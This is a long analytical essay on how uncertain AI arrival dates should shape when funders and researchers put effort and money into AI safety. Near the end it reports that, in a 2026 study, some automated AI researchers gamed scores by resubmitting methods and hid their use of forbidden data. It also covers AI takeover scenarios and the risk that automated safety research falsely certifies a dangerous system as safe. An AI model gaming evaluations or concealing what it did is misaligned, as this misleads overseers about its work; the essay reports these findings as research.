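Cotton-Barratt gives the range of estimates but does not calculate how it affects the result. In the direct model, multiplying the lowest estimate of each ratio gives a soon-to-late value ratio of 0.12, which makes late work about eight times as valuable. Multiplying the highest estimates makes soon work 153 times as valuable. The growth model's ratio ranges from 0.17 to 17. These are outer limits, because probably no single researcher held all the lowest or all the highest estimates.

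It is more informative to change one estimate at a time and keep the others at their medians.

| Estimate changed in the direct model | v(S)/v(L) with the lowest estimate | v(S)/v(L) with the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2.6 | 26 |
| Usefulness kept by present work | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Total work before the deadline | 0.46 | 9.9 |

Only the estimate of total work can reverse the result by itself. One researcher thought the late scenario would receive just 1.4 times as much work as the soon one, which puts late work ahead when the other ratios are at their median values. Every probability estimate Cotton-Barratt collected, even the lowest, leaves soon work ahead in this model, although much of the public argument is about when AI will arrive.

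When researchers disagree this much, averaging their final ratios gives contradictory results. Suppose one adviser estimates that soon work is ten times as valuable as late work, and another estimates that it is a tenth as valuable. The average ratio of soon value to late value is about five, which favours soon work, but the average ratio of late value to soon value is also about five, which favours late work. The funder should average the estimates for soon work and for late work separately and then divide one average by the other, as Cotton-Barratt notes in his appendix.

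The assumption of logarithmic returns matters as much as the estimates do. The essay on real-world returns mentions research by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in scientific fields with the total number of contributors. He found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root relationship in young ones. If success grows with the square root of total work, marginal value falls as 1/√r, so ten times as much work makes an extra unit worth about a third as much. The ratio in the direct model then drops from 3.3 to about 1.0, which removes the advantage of soon work. With no diminishing returns, the ratio would be 0.33, making late work three times as valuable. AI safety was certainly a young field in 2015, but it is hard to say whether it still is. The number of first-rate contributors may also be a poor measure of progress.

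Returns may also not diminish if part of the job is large and predictable. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* describes a task with an uncertain part and a routine part that is known to need 1,000 units of work. If only 500 units will be done in total in the soon scenario, an extra unit there achieves nothing, however neglected the problem is. So a funder who thinks that making AI safe needs at least some known amount of work should check that this much can be done in the soon scenario. The argument for soon work depends on the difficulty being truly uncertain, with a fair chance that the problem is easy enough to solve in the time available.

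The growth model is fragile for a different reason. It credits late work with growth all the way to the deadline, but growth of 20% a year can't last for many decades in any field. In the earlier example, 100 researcher-years of past work grew by 20% a year. Suppose, again with invented figures, that growth stops after fifteen years because everyone willing and able to do the work is already doing it, and that annual work stays flat from then on. The extra researcher-year has produced about 15 researcher-years by then and adds no more. By year thirty the total is about 5,400, and the extra share has shrunk from 1% to 0.3%. If L's deadline is in year thirty and S's is before the growth stops, the ratio in the growth model rises from 0.66 to about 2.3, which puts soon work ahead.

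### Break-even with 2026 forecasts

The 2015 estimates are all too old to use in a present decision. More than half of the researchers' soon period, which ran to 2035, has passed, and forecasters now expect AI much earlier than most of the researchers did. The ratio of ten for total work was for a cut-off twenty years away, so it doesn't apply to a cut-off in January 2029. A funder who put a 2026 probability into the formula but kept the old values of 1.5 and 10 would get a meaningless result.

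The formula itself is still useful, because she can turn it around. She puts in the probabilities she has and asks how large the ratio of total work must be for soon work to win. If the two kinds of work are equally nearsighted, soon work is the better choice in the direct model when

r(L)/r(S) > p(L)/p(S)

Kokotajlo's March forecast gave the soon scenario a 28% chance, with the cut-off in January 2029. If the late scenario has the remaining 72%, then, other things equal, one more unit of soon work is worth more than one more unit of late work when the late scenario will receive more than 72/28, or about 2.6, times as much work as the soon one. If present work also keeps 1.5 times as much of its usefulness in the soon scenario as in the late one, that threshold falls to about 1.7 times.

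With square-root returns she has to square the threshold, so she needs a much larger difference in total work.

| Probability of the soon scenario | Soon work wins if r(L)/r(S) exceeds (logarithmic returns) | Soon work wins if r(L)/r(S) exceeds (square-root returns) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 16 |
| 28% | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 63% | 0.59 | 0.34 |

The 20% is Ord's figure for the next five years, and the 63% is Kokotajlo's with the cut-off moved to the end of the next presidential term. If the soon scenario is at least as likely as the late one, one more unit of soon work is worth more than one more unit of late work as long as the late scenario will receive more work, which it almost certainly will.

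Nobody has measured r(L)/r(S) for any of these cut-offs. Delaney mentions that it could be interesting to analyse how much effort now goes towards different arrival dates. Even a careful count of present effort would leave most of r unknown, because most of the work on a late scenario has yet to happen. AI systems may do much of that work, which could make r far larger than any projection from the number of human researchers.

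Growth rates give a rough estimate of the ratio. If total work on AI safety grows steadily and the same fraction of it is useful in either scenario, the ratio depends only on the growth rate and the gap between soon and late arrival. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. Total work takes about ten years to grow by a factor of 2.6 at 10%, and about four years at 25%. With a 28% chance of soon arrival, the funder should therefore prefer soon work if she expects the gap to be longer than four to ten years, depending on the growth rate. Funding has recently grown faster. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, and at that pace a gap of a year and a half would be enough to favour soon work. But useful work probably grows more slowly than funding, since new researchers take time to train.

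These thresholds come from the direct model, which leaves out any further work a grant attracts. To include that work, the funder multiplies the threshold by the late multiplier and divides it by the soon one. If a late grant leads to three times as much work by the late deadline as a soon grant does by the soon deadline, the threshold rises from 2.6 to 7.7. The late scenario would then have to arrive about nine years after the soon one if growth is 25% a year, or about twenty-one years after it if growth is 10%.

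## Valuing projects that take years to pay off

A grant that attracts further work is useful only if that work arrives before the deadline. To value a slow project, a funder needs to know what it gains from an early start and how likely the project is to pay off too late.

### What makes work more valuable early or late

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) describes five effects that make an hour of work more or less valuable depending on when someone does it. Only nearsightedness, the difficulty of knowing far ahead which work will help, favours late work. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may then learn that another risk was larger, that she should have worked on policy, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. If she had waited, she would have known more and had better tools. Ord thought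 it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

Course setting favours early work. It means finding out whether a community is heading in the right direction and changing direction if it isn't. Ord's example is a community that trains specialists in one risk when it should be building up general-purpose skills. Each year it delays finding this out, it trains more people in the wrong skills.

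Self-improvement also favours early work, because someone who takes a degree at the start of her career has more years to use it. Ord counts better time management and political influence as self-improvement, provided the gains last and take little effort to maintain. An organisation can improve itself too, above all by becoming less likely to collapse.

The argument for early growth is that money earns interest and recruits bring in other recruits. At a return of a few percent a year, money buys twice as much work after two or three decades. Ord thought an extra hour of early movement-building could well produce a hundred extra hours later. But growth levels off once the people easiest to interest have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

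The last effect, serial depth, is that some work has to happen in stages. Even with more builders, the tenth storey of a skyscraper can't be started before the ninth, and deep research may be similar. That is a reason to start early, but Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others. The business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most.

On balance, Ord wanted meta-level work to come first, partly because people can redirect money, influence and supporters when they learn more, so poor foresight wastes little of them. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, wins academic respect or helps to attract donors, but he valued it for those effects rather than for its results.

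### How an uncertain deadline weakens the case for meta-level work

Ord thought it quite plausible that, with a deadline 25 to 35 years away, labour spent on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value. His figure for specific research was a tenth, so an hour of meta-level work would be about a hundred times as valuable as an hour of object-level work.

Both factors are smaller if the deadline is closer. Suppose they build up at a steady rate over thirty years. Research loses about 7% of its value for each year between the work and the deadline, and meta-level work gains about 8%. With a deadline five years away, research done now keeps 68% of its value and an hour of meta-level work becomes about one and a half hours. The advantage of meta-level work is then only about two to one, and it disappears if new recruits take several years to train.

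This doesn't refute Ord's plan, because meta-level work has such a large advantage in the late scenario that it is still much better on average. But it does show that a community shouldn't do only meta-level work. In the soon scenario, that would leave no object-level work done, and with logarithmic returns the first such work is the most valuable. Ord asked only for more meta-level work, so he could accept this.

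Transformative AI did not arrive in the decade after the essay, so meta-level work from 2014 had time to pay off. In 2026, an EA Forum curator promoted the Global Priorities Project essay again and asked whether the community should have focused more on building funding, power, general expertise and membership. One reader answered that the community still lacked the talent and power that big problems need, and that it had several times taken people and money away from projects that were growing well. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests the community may not have followed Ord's advice very far.

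### The correction for lateness

The simplest way to allow for an uncertain deadline is to multiply a project's value by the chance that it pays off in time:

expected value = value if on time × chance of paying off before the deadline

After finishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, Ord thought there was no time to write another. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, he says he now thinks he overestimated the strength of that argument. A book needs about five years to have real impact, including planning, getting a contract, writing, the publisher's schedule and at least a year for readers to take it up. Ord thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so a new book would keep 80% of the value it would have if he were sure of being on time.

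According to an 80,000 Hours summary of his July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord allows for a larger loss. A five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, but that matters little if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative. A project that is ten times better and loses half its value is still five times better. At a 50% loss, a project needs to be only twice as good as the alternative to break even.

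The correction depends on the forecast. Greenblatt's 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years would halve the value of a five-year project that has to pay off before that automation arrives. Even a project that pays off at the end of 2027 loses 35 to 65% of its value on the forecast that Lifland and colleagues published in November 2026. The loss also grows if the project overruns. Ord's distribution puts a 20% chance on the first five years and about 30% on the next seven, so a book planned for five years that comes out two years late keeps about 71% of its value instead of 80%.

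When a project pays off gradually, as many do, the funder should correct each part of the benefit separately. If half of a training programme's benefit comes after five years and half after twelve, then on Ord's distribution the programme keeps 80% of the first half and 50% of the second, or 65% overall.

Ord guesses that someone whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time after considering AI timelines, because it is often several times better than their second best. He gives examples of how much such projects can achieve. In 2009 he and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to give part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. Ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying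 to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

These examples were chosen after they had succeeded. A funder considering a new project has to average in the organisations that closed after two years and the books that nobody read. "Ten times better" has to describe the project's expected value, estimated before anyone knows the outcome, and far fewer projects meet that standard.

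The correction for lateness leaves out the advantage of doing direct work now, while it is more neglected. Ord thinks this sometimes has a bigger effect than the risk of being late.

### Levin's master's degree

Trevor Levin (2026) allows for both effects in an essay for the blog Multiplier. In his example, someone could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy instead of going straight into an entry-level policy job. The degree would make her 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036. After that, the rest of her CV would matter more, and the degree would make no difference.

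Suppose someone is deciding whether to start work now or get a degree first. If she plans around a single arrival date for transformative AI, such as the end of 2033, the options are equally valuable, because she can do either seven years of ordinary work or, after the degree, five years of work that is 1.4 times as good. Levin finds that the degree is slightly better when she plans around a probability distribution of arrival dates instead.

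Levin then drops the idea of a deadline, because the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out will probably come both before and after any particular milestone. People have probably made some of them already, and if humanity survives the arrival of dangerous AI, it will still have to decide how to use AI well. So Levin gives each period a share of the decisions' total importance. Greenblatt endorsed these shares in a conversation as roughly right. They are weighted later than his forecast for AI itself. Levin reads Greenblatt as giving a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by March 2031, but only 40% of decision importance falls before 2033.

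| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without the leverage weights, the degree wins. If she starts work at once, she is there for the first three periods, which gives a total of 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.20, or 0.60. If she studies first, she misses the first period and is 1.4 times as effective in the next two, for a total of 0.63. (The years after 2036 are the same either way.)

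The leverage weights reflect how much a given effort achieves in each period. Levin expects it to achieve more if AI comes soon. With these weights, starting work at once scores 0.87 and getting the degree first scores 0.61, so it is better to skip the degree.

Levin took these rough weights from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey by Coefficient Giving, and he writes that "quite possibly these are totally wrong". He thinks the arguments for a larger difference are about as good as those for a smaller one.

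But the conclusion also holds for weights well below 3. With the other numbers unchanged, the degree is the worse choice whenever work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work between 2029 and 2036. If Levin's weights are right, the degree would have to double her effectiveness for her to break even. She could also study part-time, and would break even if she kept up 60% of her normal work.

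The same shares determine how much value a project loses from any delay. A project that starts to help in a later year has to be better than one that helps from now on, by enough to make up for the importance it misses.

| Project starts to help in | Importance still to come | The same, with leverage | How many times better it must be, with leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 85% | 56% | 1.8 |
| 2033 | 60% | 32% | 3.1 |
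| 2037 | 40% | 13% | 7.8 |

Ord's project with ten times the impact would still be the better choice if it started to help in 2037. One with three times the impact would not quite be worth it if it started to help in 2033. A funder who uses these shares and also corrects for lateness would double-count the chance that the important decisions come before the project is ready.

Levin doesn't advise everyone against a master's degree, and he is not sure that the AI safety field as a whole divides its effort badly. A degree is a fairly flexible investment, but research designed for a late scenario is less flexible because it also suffers from nearsightedness.

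### When to spend money

Nobody can save an hour of work for later, except by turning it into something else, such as money or training. People can save money, and it earns a return until they spend it.

Suppose a funder can spend a dollar now or invest it for five years. Spending it now pays for work that helps whether AI comes soon or late, while investing it lets the dollar grow but helps only if AI takes more than five years. If there is a 20% chance that AI arrives within five years, and the work is equally valuable in both scenarios, she needs a return of about 4.6% a year to break even. With a 50% chance, she needs about 15%. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) puts the historical return on American shares at around 8.5%, so on this simple calculation she should invest if she accepts Ord's forecast and spend now if she accepts Greenblatt's.

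The answer depends on how much other work each scenario will receive. If the late scenario will receive twice as much total work as the soon one, a dollar's worth of work there does half as much good, and the return she needs on Ord's forecast rises to about 8.4%. If it will receive more than twice as much, spending now is the better choice even for her. The calculation leaves out one reason to wait, nearsightedness.

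Michael Dickens built a fuller model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* In it, donors start with a fixed sum and decide once a decade how much of it to spend on safety research. They don't know when artificial general intelligence will arrive or how much research will make it safe. If they have funded too little research by then, everyone dies. Otherwise, they can spend whatever money is left on other good things.

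If the median arrival date is around 2050, the donors should spend at most about 3% of their money a year. If it is a decade away, they should spend 5% a year for that decade. If it is a century away, they should spend nothing for fifty years and about 1% a year after that. Dickens calls this a toy model and trusts the direction of its results more than the exact numbers.

The rates are low partly because leftover money has value in the model. When Dickens gave it no value in an earlier draft, the donors spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything at once. For a funder who cares only about preventing extinction, 5% is therefore too low for a deadline ten years away.

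In a comment, Dickens applied the model to labour. He assumed that the community had 1% of the workers it needed, that recruitment and training increased their number by 20% a year, and that the median arrival date for AI was 2050. The model then recommended no direct research until 2050. This plan is far more extreme than Ord's, since no direct research would have been done in the half of cases where AI arrives before the median date. Presumably the model produces this result because 1% of the necessary workforce would probably fail in those cases anyway. Dickens was not sure he had modelled labour correctly.

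Cook and Corlouer let their funder buy two things, research and influence over AI developers. The chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. They estimated that the community was spending at most 3% of its capital a year on AI risk, and found that it should spend much more. These are the approximate average rates they recommended for the years up to 2030:

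| Difficulty of making AI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5 to 6.5% |

The S-shaped curve explains why a hard problem calls for the fastest spending when the median is 2030 but the slowest when it is later. A funder with little time has to try to reach the steep part of the curve immediately. With more time, she can save until she can afford to reach it. For the same reason, a small funder should save more than a large one. Logarithmic returns would give different results, because the first dollar would always be the most useful.

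Cook and Corlouer also allowed for research and influence to lose value over time. They guessed that 1 to 30% of research on current language models would still be useful if AI arrived in 2050, which means a loss of 3 to 12% a year. Ord's guess of a tenth after about thirty years falls inside that range. Influence loses value much faster in their model, halving in under three years. If that is right, political influence is a poor example of lasting self-improvement, and a funder should buy it shortly before she needs it. But she can't be sure when that will be, so fast-fading influence can also be a reason to spend heavily now in case AI comes soon.

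Their numbers are fragile. The model has about forty inputs, and Cook says he spent as little as five minutes on some of his guesses. The model also leaves out research that other people would do anyway, which the two consider its biggest weakness, especially if AI comes late. They found that a warning shortly before AI arrives would greatly improve the chance of success, because the funder could spend her reserves at the last minute. But the model lets the returns to spending change when the warning comes, and if they do change, the result depends on whether one counts money in dollars or in millions of dollars.

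The table's dates also need adjusting, because a 2030 median was eight years away in 2022 and so corresponds to 2034 for someone deciding in 2026. Ord's median of 2038 falls between the first two columns, so the recommended spending rate for a problem of medium difficulty would be between 12 and 30% a year. Cook and Corlouer assumed the whole community had about $4 billion for AI risk. Coefficient Giving expected to commit $1 billion, a quarter of that sum, in 2026 alone, so funders may already be spending about as fast as the model recommends, unless their capital has grown a lot since 2022.

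## Whether effort achieves more if AI arrives early

In Levin's example, the master's degree was a bad choice only because he gave extra weight to work done before 2029. That weight represents leverage, which is how much an effort achieves if a given scenario happens.

In November 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo asked other forum users whether effort achieves more if AI arrives early (kokotajlod, 2020, *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*). He had begun to expect AI earlier and was rethinking his priorities. He suspected that scenarios where AI arrives soon might deserve extra weight because fewer people would be working on safety in them, but he was very unsure which considerations mattered most. In 2026, Greenblatt and Forethought still gave different answers.

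### Greenblatt's reasons for favouring the soon scenario

In his reply to Ord, Greenblatt agreed with much of *Broad Timelines* but argued that most people should focus on AI arriving soon. He thinks early arrival is fairly likely, and he expects work aimed at it to stay useful if AI comes late. He also thinks effort has more leverage in the soon scenario, for four reasons:

- The risk is more neglected now than it will be later.
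- Less will have changed by the time AI arrives, so people can aim their work better.
- The soon scenario is more dangerous, and most kinds of work achieve more where the danger is greater.
- People can think about a near event concretely, which he expects to protect them from some biases.

Cotton-Barratt's direct model already contains the first two, as the ratio of total work and the ratio of nearsightedness. The median estimates of these ratios from 2015 multiply to 15, so work on risks that may arrive soon had fifteen times the leverage of work on risks that may arrive late, before accounting for probabilities. A funder who enters her own estimates of the ratios into the model would count neglect twice if she also added a bonus for it.

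The argument from danger is new, and it depends on how great the danger is. Suppose a unit of work raises the odds of survival by a tenth. If the chance of survival is 50% in the soon scenario and 90% in the late one, the unit adds 2.4 percentage points to the first and 0.8 to the second. If a pessimist is right that the chances are 5% and 50%, it adds 0.5 of a point to the first and 2.4 to the second, so work on the late scenario achieves five times as much. Greenblatt acknowledges that this reason is sensitive to his views on risk and on which work is best.

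Delaney makes the same point about optimists and pessimists. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely will see most of the remaining danger as coming from AI that arrives unusually early. If AI has a 20% chance of arriving soon, with a 50% risk of catastrophe in that case, and an 80% chance of arriving late, with a 5% risk, then early arrival accounts for about 70% of the total risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may do better to work on late arrival, where success is still possible.

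Greenblatt offers no evidence that thinking concretely helps. It plausibly does, but people who can picture the next two years in detail may also become too confident in their predictions.

Another argument for soon work is that late work can often wait. Suppose a hundred researchers think AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in ten. If they split their time evenly for the first five years, the soon scenario gets 250 researcher-years. If AI has not arrived by then, they all turn to the late scenario, which ends up with 750. If they work only on the soon scenario for the first five years, each scenario gets 500. With equal probabilities and logarithmic returns, 500 each is the best division.

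Forethought answers that some work on risks that may arrive late will achieve less if it is delayed. For example, building an AI safety community in China will probably take a long time, and a politician who starts in state office needs years to reach a more influential one.

A commenter on Ord's essay objected that alignment research is less likely to succeed if AI arrives early, and that too few people work on delaying AI. If that is right, early arrival would make some work more effective and other work less effective. Another commenter, replying to Greenblatt, doubted that work focused on early arrival does little harm if AI arrives late. The commenter gave the example of Anthropic, which they believe uses the possibility of early arrival to justify building the most advanced AI itself.

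### What survival is worth in each scenario

Greenblatt's reasons concern how much a person can reduce the risk. In Forethought's January 2026 note, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill add that avoiding an AI takeover may be worth more in some scenarios than in others. Cotton-Barratt had assumed it was worth the same in both of his scenarios.

The note has three scenarios, defined by when AI fully automates AI research and development:

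- **By the end of 2027.** A present American front-runner very likely builds transformative AI, in a world much like today's. AI then improves its own software rapidly, which makes it easier for one company or government to gain a lead that nobody else can challenge. The AI safety community has plenty of money from investments in AI companies but can't spend most of it usefully in time.
- **By the end of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, but China may have overtaken it. Other companies may have replaced today's leaders, and governments have had about a decade to get used to AI at today's level or better. Progress after automation is probably slower than in the 2027 scenario.
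- **By the end of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. The safety community has had twenty more years to learn and gather resources, though there may be few good ways left to spend them. Progress after automation is slower still.

Taylor and MacAskill then separate two ways to do good. People can reduce the risk of AI takeover, or they can improve the future that follows if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a coup that uses AI. On a scale where a takeover is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 1,

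value of takeover work = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without takeover

value of work on the future's quality = increase in that value × chance of avoiding takeover

Suppose there is an 80% chance of avoiding takeover, and a future without takeover is worth 0.27. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.0027 to expected value. Raising the value of that future from 0.27 to 0.28 adds 0.008, about three times as much.

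Several things could make the future better if AI comes later. Slower progress gives institutions more warning of problems such as pandemics and power grabs, and more time to use AI to solve them. Science and philosophy also have more years to advance. But authoritarian governments would be likely to control more of the future, and humanity would spend longer in a period when AI can help people make biological weapons but can't yet protect well against them.

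### Where the estimates come from

Taylor and MacAskill each guessed four probabilities for each scenario and multiplied them. Each probability is conditional on there being no AI takeover and on things having gone well in the rows above it.

| Probability | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
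| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure to reflect well or to reconcile different values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Extreme concentration means that fewer than twenty people control nearly all the world's resources. For 2027, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining an unchallengeable lead and a 50% chance of extreme concentration if it does, which makes a 5% risk. She gives the United States an 85% chance of such a lead and a 22% chance of a coup if it gains one, which adds about 19%. That leaves a 76% chance of avoiding extreme concentration. Her total risk for 2035 is slightly lower, but China accounts for nearly three-quarters of it.

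According to Forethought, the future is worth 30 to 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and 55 to 90% more than in the 2045 one. The second range is off because the note gives Taylor's product for 2045 as 0.14, when her four probabilities multiply to 0.157. The corrected range is roughly 60 to 75%, which doesn't change the order of the scenarios.

The note gives power concentration as the main reason the 2027 future is worse, and the influence of authoritarian governments as the main reason the 2045 future is worse. But the row on extreme concentration explains little of the gap between the 2027 and 2035 futures. If only that row differed, the 2035 future would be worth just 5% more than the 2027 one on Taylor's figures and 8% more on MacAskill's. Most of the gap comes from the rows on values and reflection, although concentration that falls short of the note's definition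 of extreme, such as a world run by a hundred people, also affects those rows.

Those are also the hardest rows to estimate. Taylor calls her figures for them "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unconfident about the reflection row. At first they both thought that later arrival probably meant a better future. After the exercise, they said they could easily have ranked the 2027 scenario first with a slightly different model or on another day. They call the note rough and care more about the idea that the value of survival can differ than about the numbers. For a funder, the 30 to 50% is best treated as an example of how large such a difference might be.

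### Applying the test to researchers and funders

Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as cutting it by 1.3 points in the 2027 scenario on Taylor's estimates, or by 1.5 points on MacAskill's. If the 2035 scenario is also twice as likely, work on the 2027 scenario has to cut the risk by 2.6 to 3.1 points to match a one-point cut in the 2035 scenario.

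If total work grows by 10% to 25% a year, it becomes two to six times as large over the eight years between the two scenarios. Other things equal, one more researcher-year then reduces the risk two to six times as much in the 2027 scenario, which is more than enough to outweigh the difference in value.

Forethought similarly concludes that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start at once probably have the most leverage if AI arrives soon, because skilled people are then scarcer than money.

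Taylor and MacAskill think funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035. New organisations and researchers take time to become useful, so a funder may not find enough good grants before the end of 2027. Suppose she has $300 million but can find good uses for only $100 million by then, and each dollar spent cuts takeover risk 2.5 times as much as it would in the 2035 scenario. If $1 million cuts the risk by one unit in the 2035 scenario, she cuts it by 250 units in the 2027 scenario and 300 in the 2035 one. The 2035 cut is worth 390 to 460 units once she allows for the better future, so her money has more leverage there. A smaller funder who can spend everything in time should focus on the 2027 scenario instead.

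Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend that work on the quality of the future focus on scenarios in which AI arrives ten or more years from now, such as in 2045. They expect the chance of avoiding takeover to be higher if AI arrives later, since more people will have worked on the problem and progress will probably be slower. They are unsure whether a later arrival would make the future easier or harder to improve. People would understand the problems better, but a government or Chinese project might be in the lead, and the safety community would probably have less influence over it than over today's leading AI companies, to which it is close.

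The recommendation therefore depends on the chance of survival, which can make only a limited difference. If humanity has a 70% chance of avoiding takeover in the soon scenario, the same improvement would be worth only 1.4 times as much in the late one, even if survival there were certain. Someone who expects the safety community to lose a third of its influence by 2045 should then prefer to work on the soon scenario. But if the chance of avoiding takeover in the soon scenario is only 20%, the improvement can be worth up to five times as much in the late one.

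Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the counterargument that much more work should go to the quality of the future and that such work has more leverage if AI arrives later. He doesn't currently accept either claim, but he is very uncertain. A reader of Forethought's note had the impression that the community gives far too little priority to the medium and long scenarios, perhaps because of social biases.

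A reader of Delaney's post suggested that it would be more useful to list concrete projects, such as international agreements or AI tools for better reasoning, and roughly estimate each one's leverage for each arrival date. This would show which projects have high leverage at every date.

### If AI systems do much of the safety research

AI systems could weaken the argument from neglect by doing a great deal of safety research just before the deadline.

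Suppose people will do 100 researcher-years of work if AI comes soon and 1,000 if it comes late. If AI systems add 900 researcher-years to each, the totals become 1,000 and 1,900, and the late total falls from 10 times the soon total to 1.9 times. With logarithmic returns, an extra human researcher-year is then worth a tenth as much as before in the soon scenario and about half as much in the late one. If 3,600 AI systems were each as productive as a human researcher, they would do the additional 900 researcher-years of work in three months.

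| AI work added | Soon total | Late total | Late total divided by soon total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 900 in both scenarios | 1,000 | 1,900 | 1.9 |
| 900 soon, 2,700 late | 1,000 | 3,700 | 3.7 |
| 900 soon, 9,000 late | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

With a 28% chance of soon arrival, soon work is the better choice only if the ratio is at least 2.6, so equal amounts of AI work would favour late work. But Forethought thinks equal amounts are unlikely, because progress is probably slower in the later scenarios, which leaves more time to use AI researchers before their successors become too powerful to control. In this example, soon work is still the better choice if the late scenario gets at least 1.75 times as much AI work as the soon one.

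AI systems also add nothing to safety unless the people who control them assign them to it. A company racing a competitor may use nearly all of them to make its AI more capable, which would also bring the deadline closer. So persuading companies in advance to reserve AI labour for safety could achieve a lot if AI arrives early, for the same reason that ordinary research would achieve less.

### What automated researchers could do in 2026

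*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how much safety research AI systems can do without human direction. Chen was an Anthropic fellow, Kirchner worked at the company, and the automated researchers ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8.

The study covered ten faults that developers can already measure with public tests, including deception, agreeing with users to flatter them, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five AI researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small language model for about half an hour, and shared the result with the others before trying again. The researchers could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use data from the tests.

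The score combined three to five tests for each fault. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that achieved nothing on one test scored zero even if it did well on the others. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

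The best-scoring methods improved the models on all ten faults, including on a test that the AI researchers had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, models trained with these methods did better than the untrained models in almost every case.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. The best AI method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the AI researchers from a human idea did not improve their results. Each AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing used for training, compared with $150 an hour for a human. Running five of them for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, while a single eight-hour human proposal would cost $1,200.

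The comparison favours the AI systems because they could learn from each result and try again, while the human researchers had to submit a single untested idea. The winning AI method was also the best of about 150, so some of its advantage was probably luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also detected cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) and excluded those runs. Some AI systems resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and some hid that they had used forbidden data.

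The experiment still shows that AI can already do some safety research cheaply. A funder should now expect less from paying people to search for training methods that score well on existing tests, because AI systems can do much of that work shortly before the deadline. The human work that made the search possible has kept more of its value. Chen and colleagues imagine people choosing or building the tests, AI systems searching for methods, and people refining the best methods. If a better test makes 900 researcher-years of AI work 1% more useful, it adds the equivalent of nine researcher-years.

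### Why AI work may count for less than it seems

The experiment worked because the researchers could measure success. But much of safety research has no reliable test, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive anyone.

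Developers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, because they can't safely give a very powerful system the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. They must then judge what the results imply about the real system, and people often judge this kind of question badly. An AI trained on people's approval will learn to produce work that looks right to them, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones they are least likely to notice. The first clear sign of such a mistake could be a catastrophe, whereas in most sciences later experiments would expose it.

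AIs that do research are also likely to make the same mistakes, because many of them share the same training. Suppose three safety checks each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, all three will pass it only 0.1% of the time. If one shared flaw causes all their errors, all three will pass it 10% of the time. A thousand studies by copies of one model may therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand studies by different people.

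Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways that automation might still succeed. One is to train AI on problems that people can check and study how well its skills carry over to problems they can't. The other is to break hard judgements into easier parts. Neither approach is ready, so a funder shouldn't yet count AI work on these problems as equal to human work.

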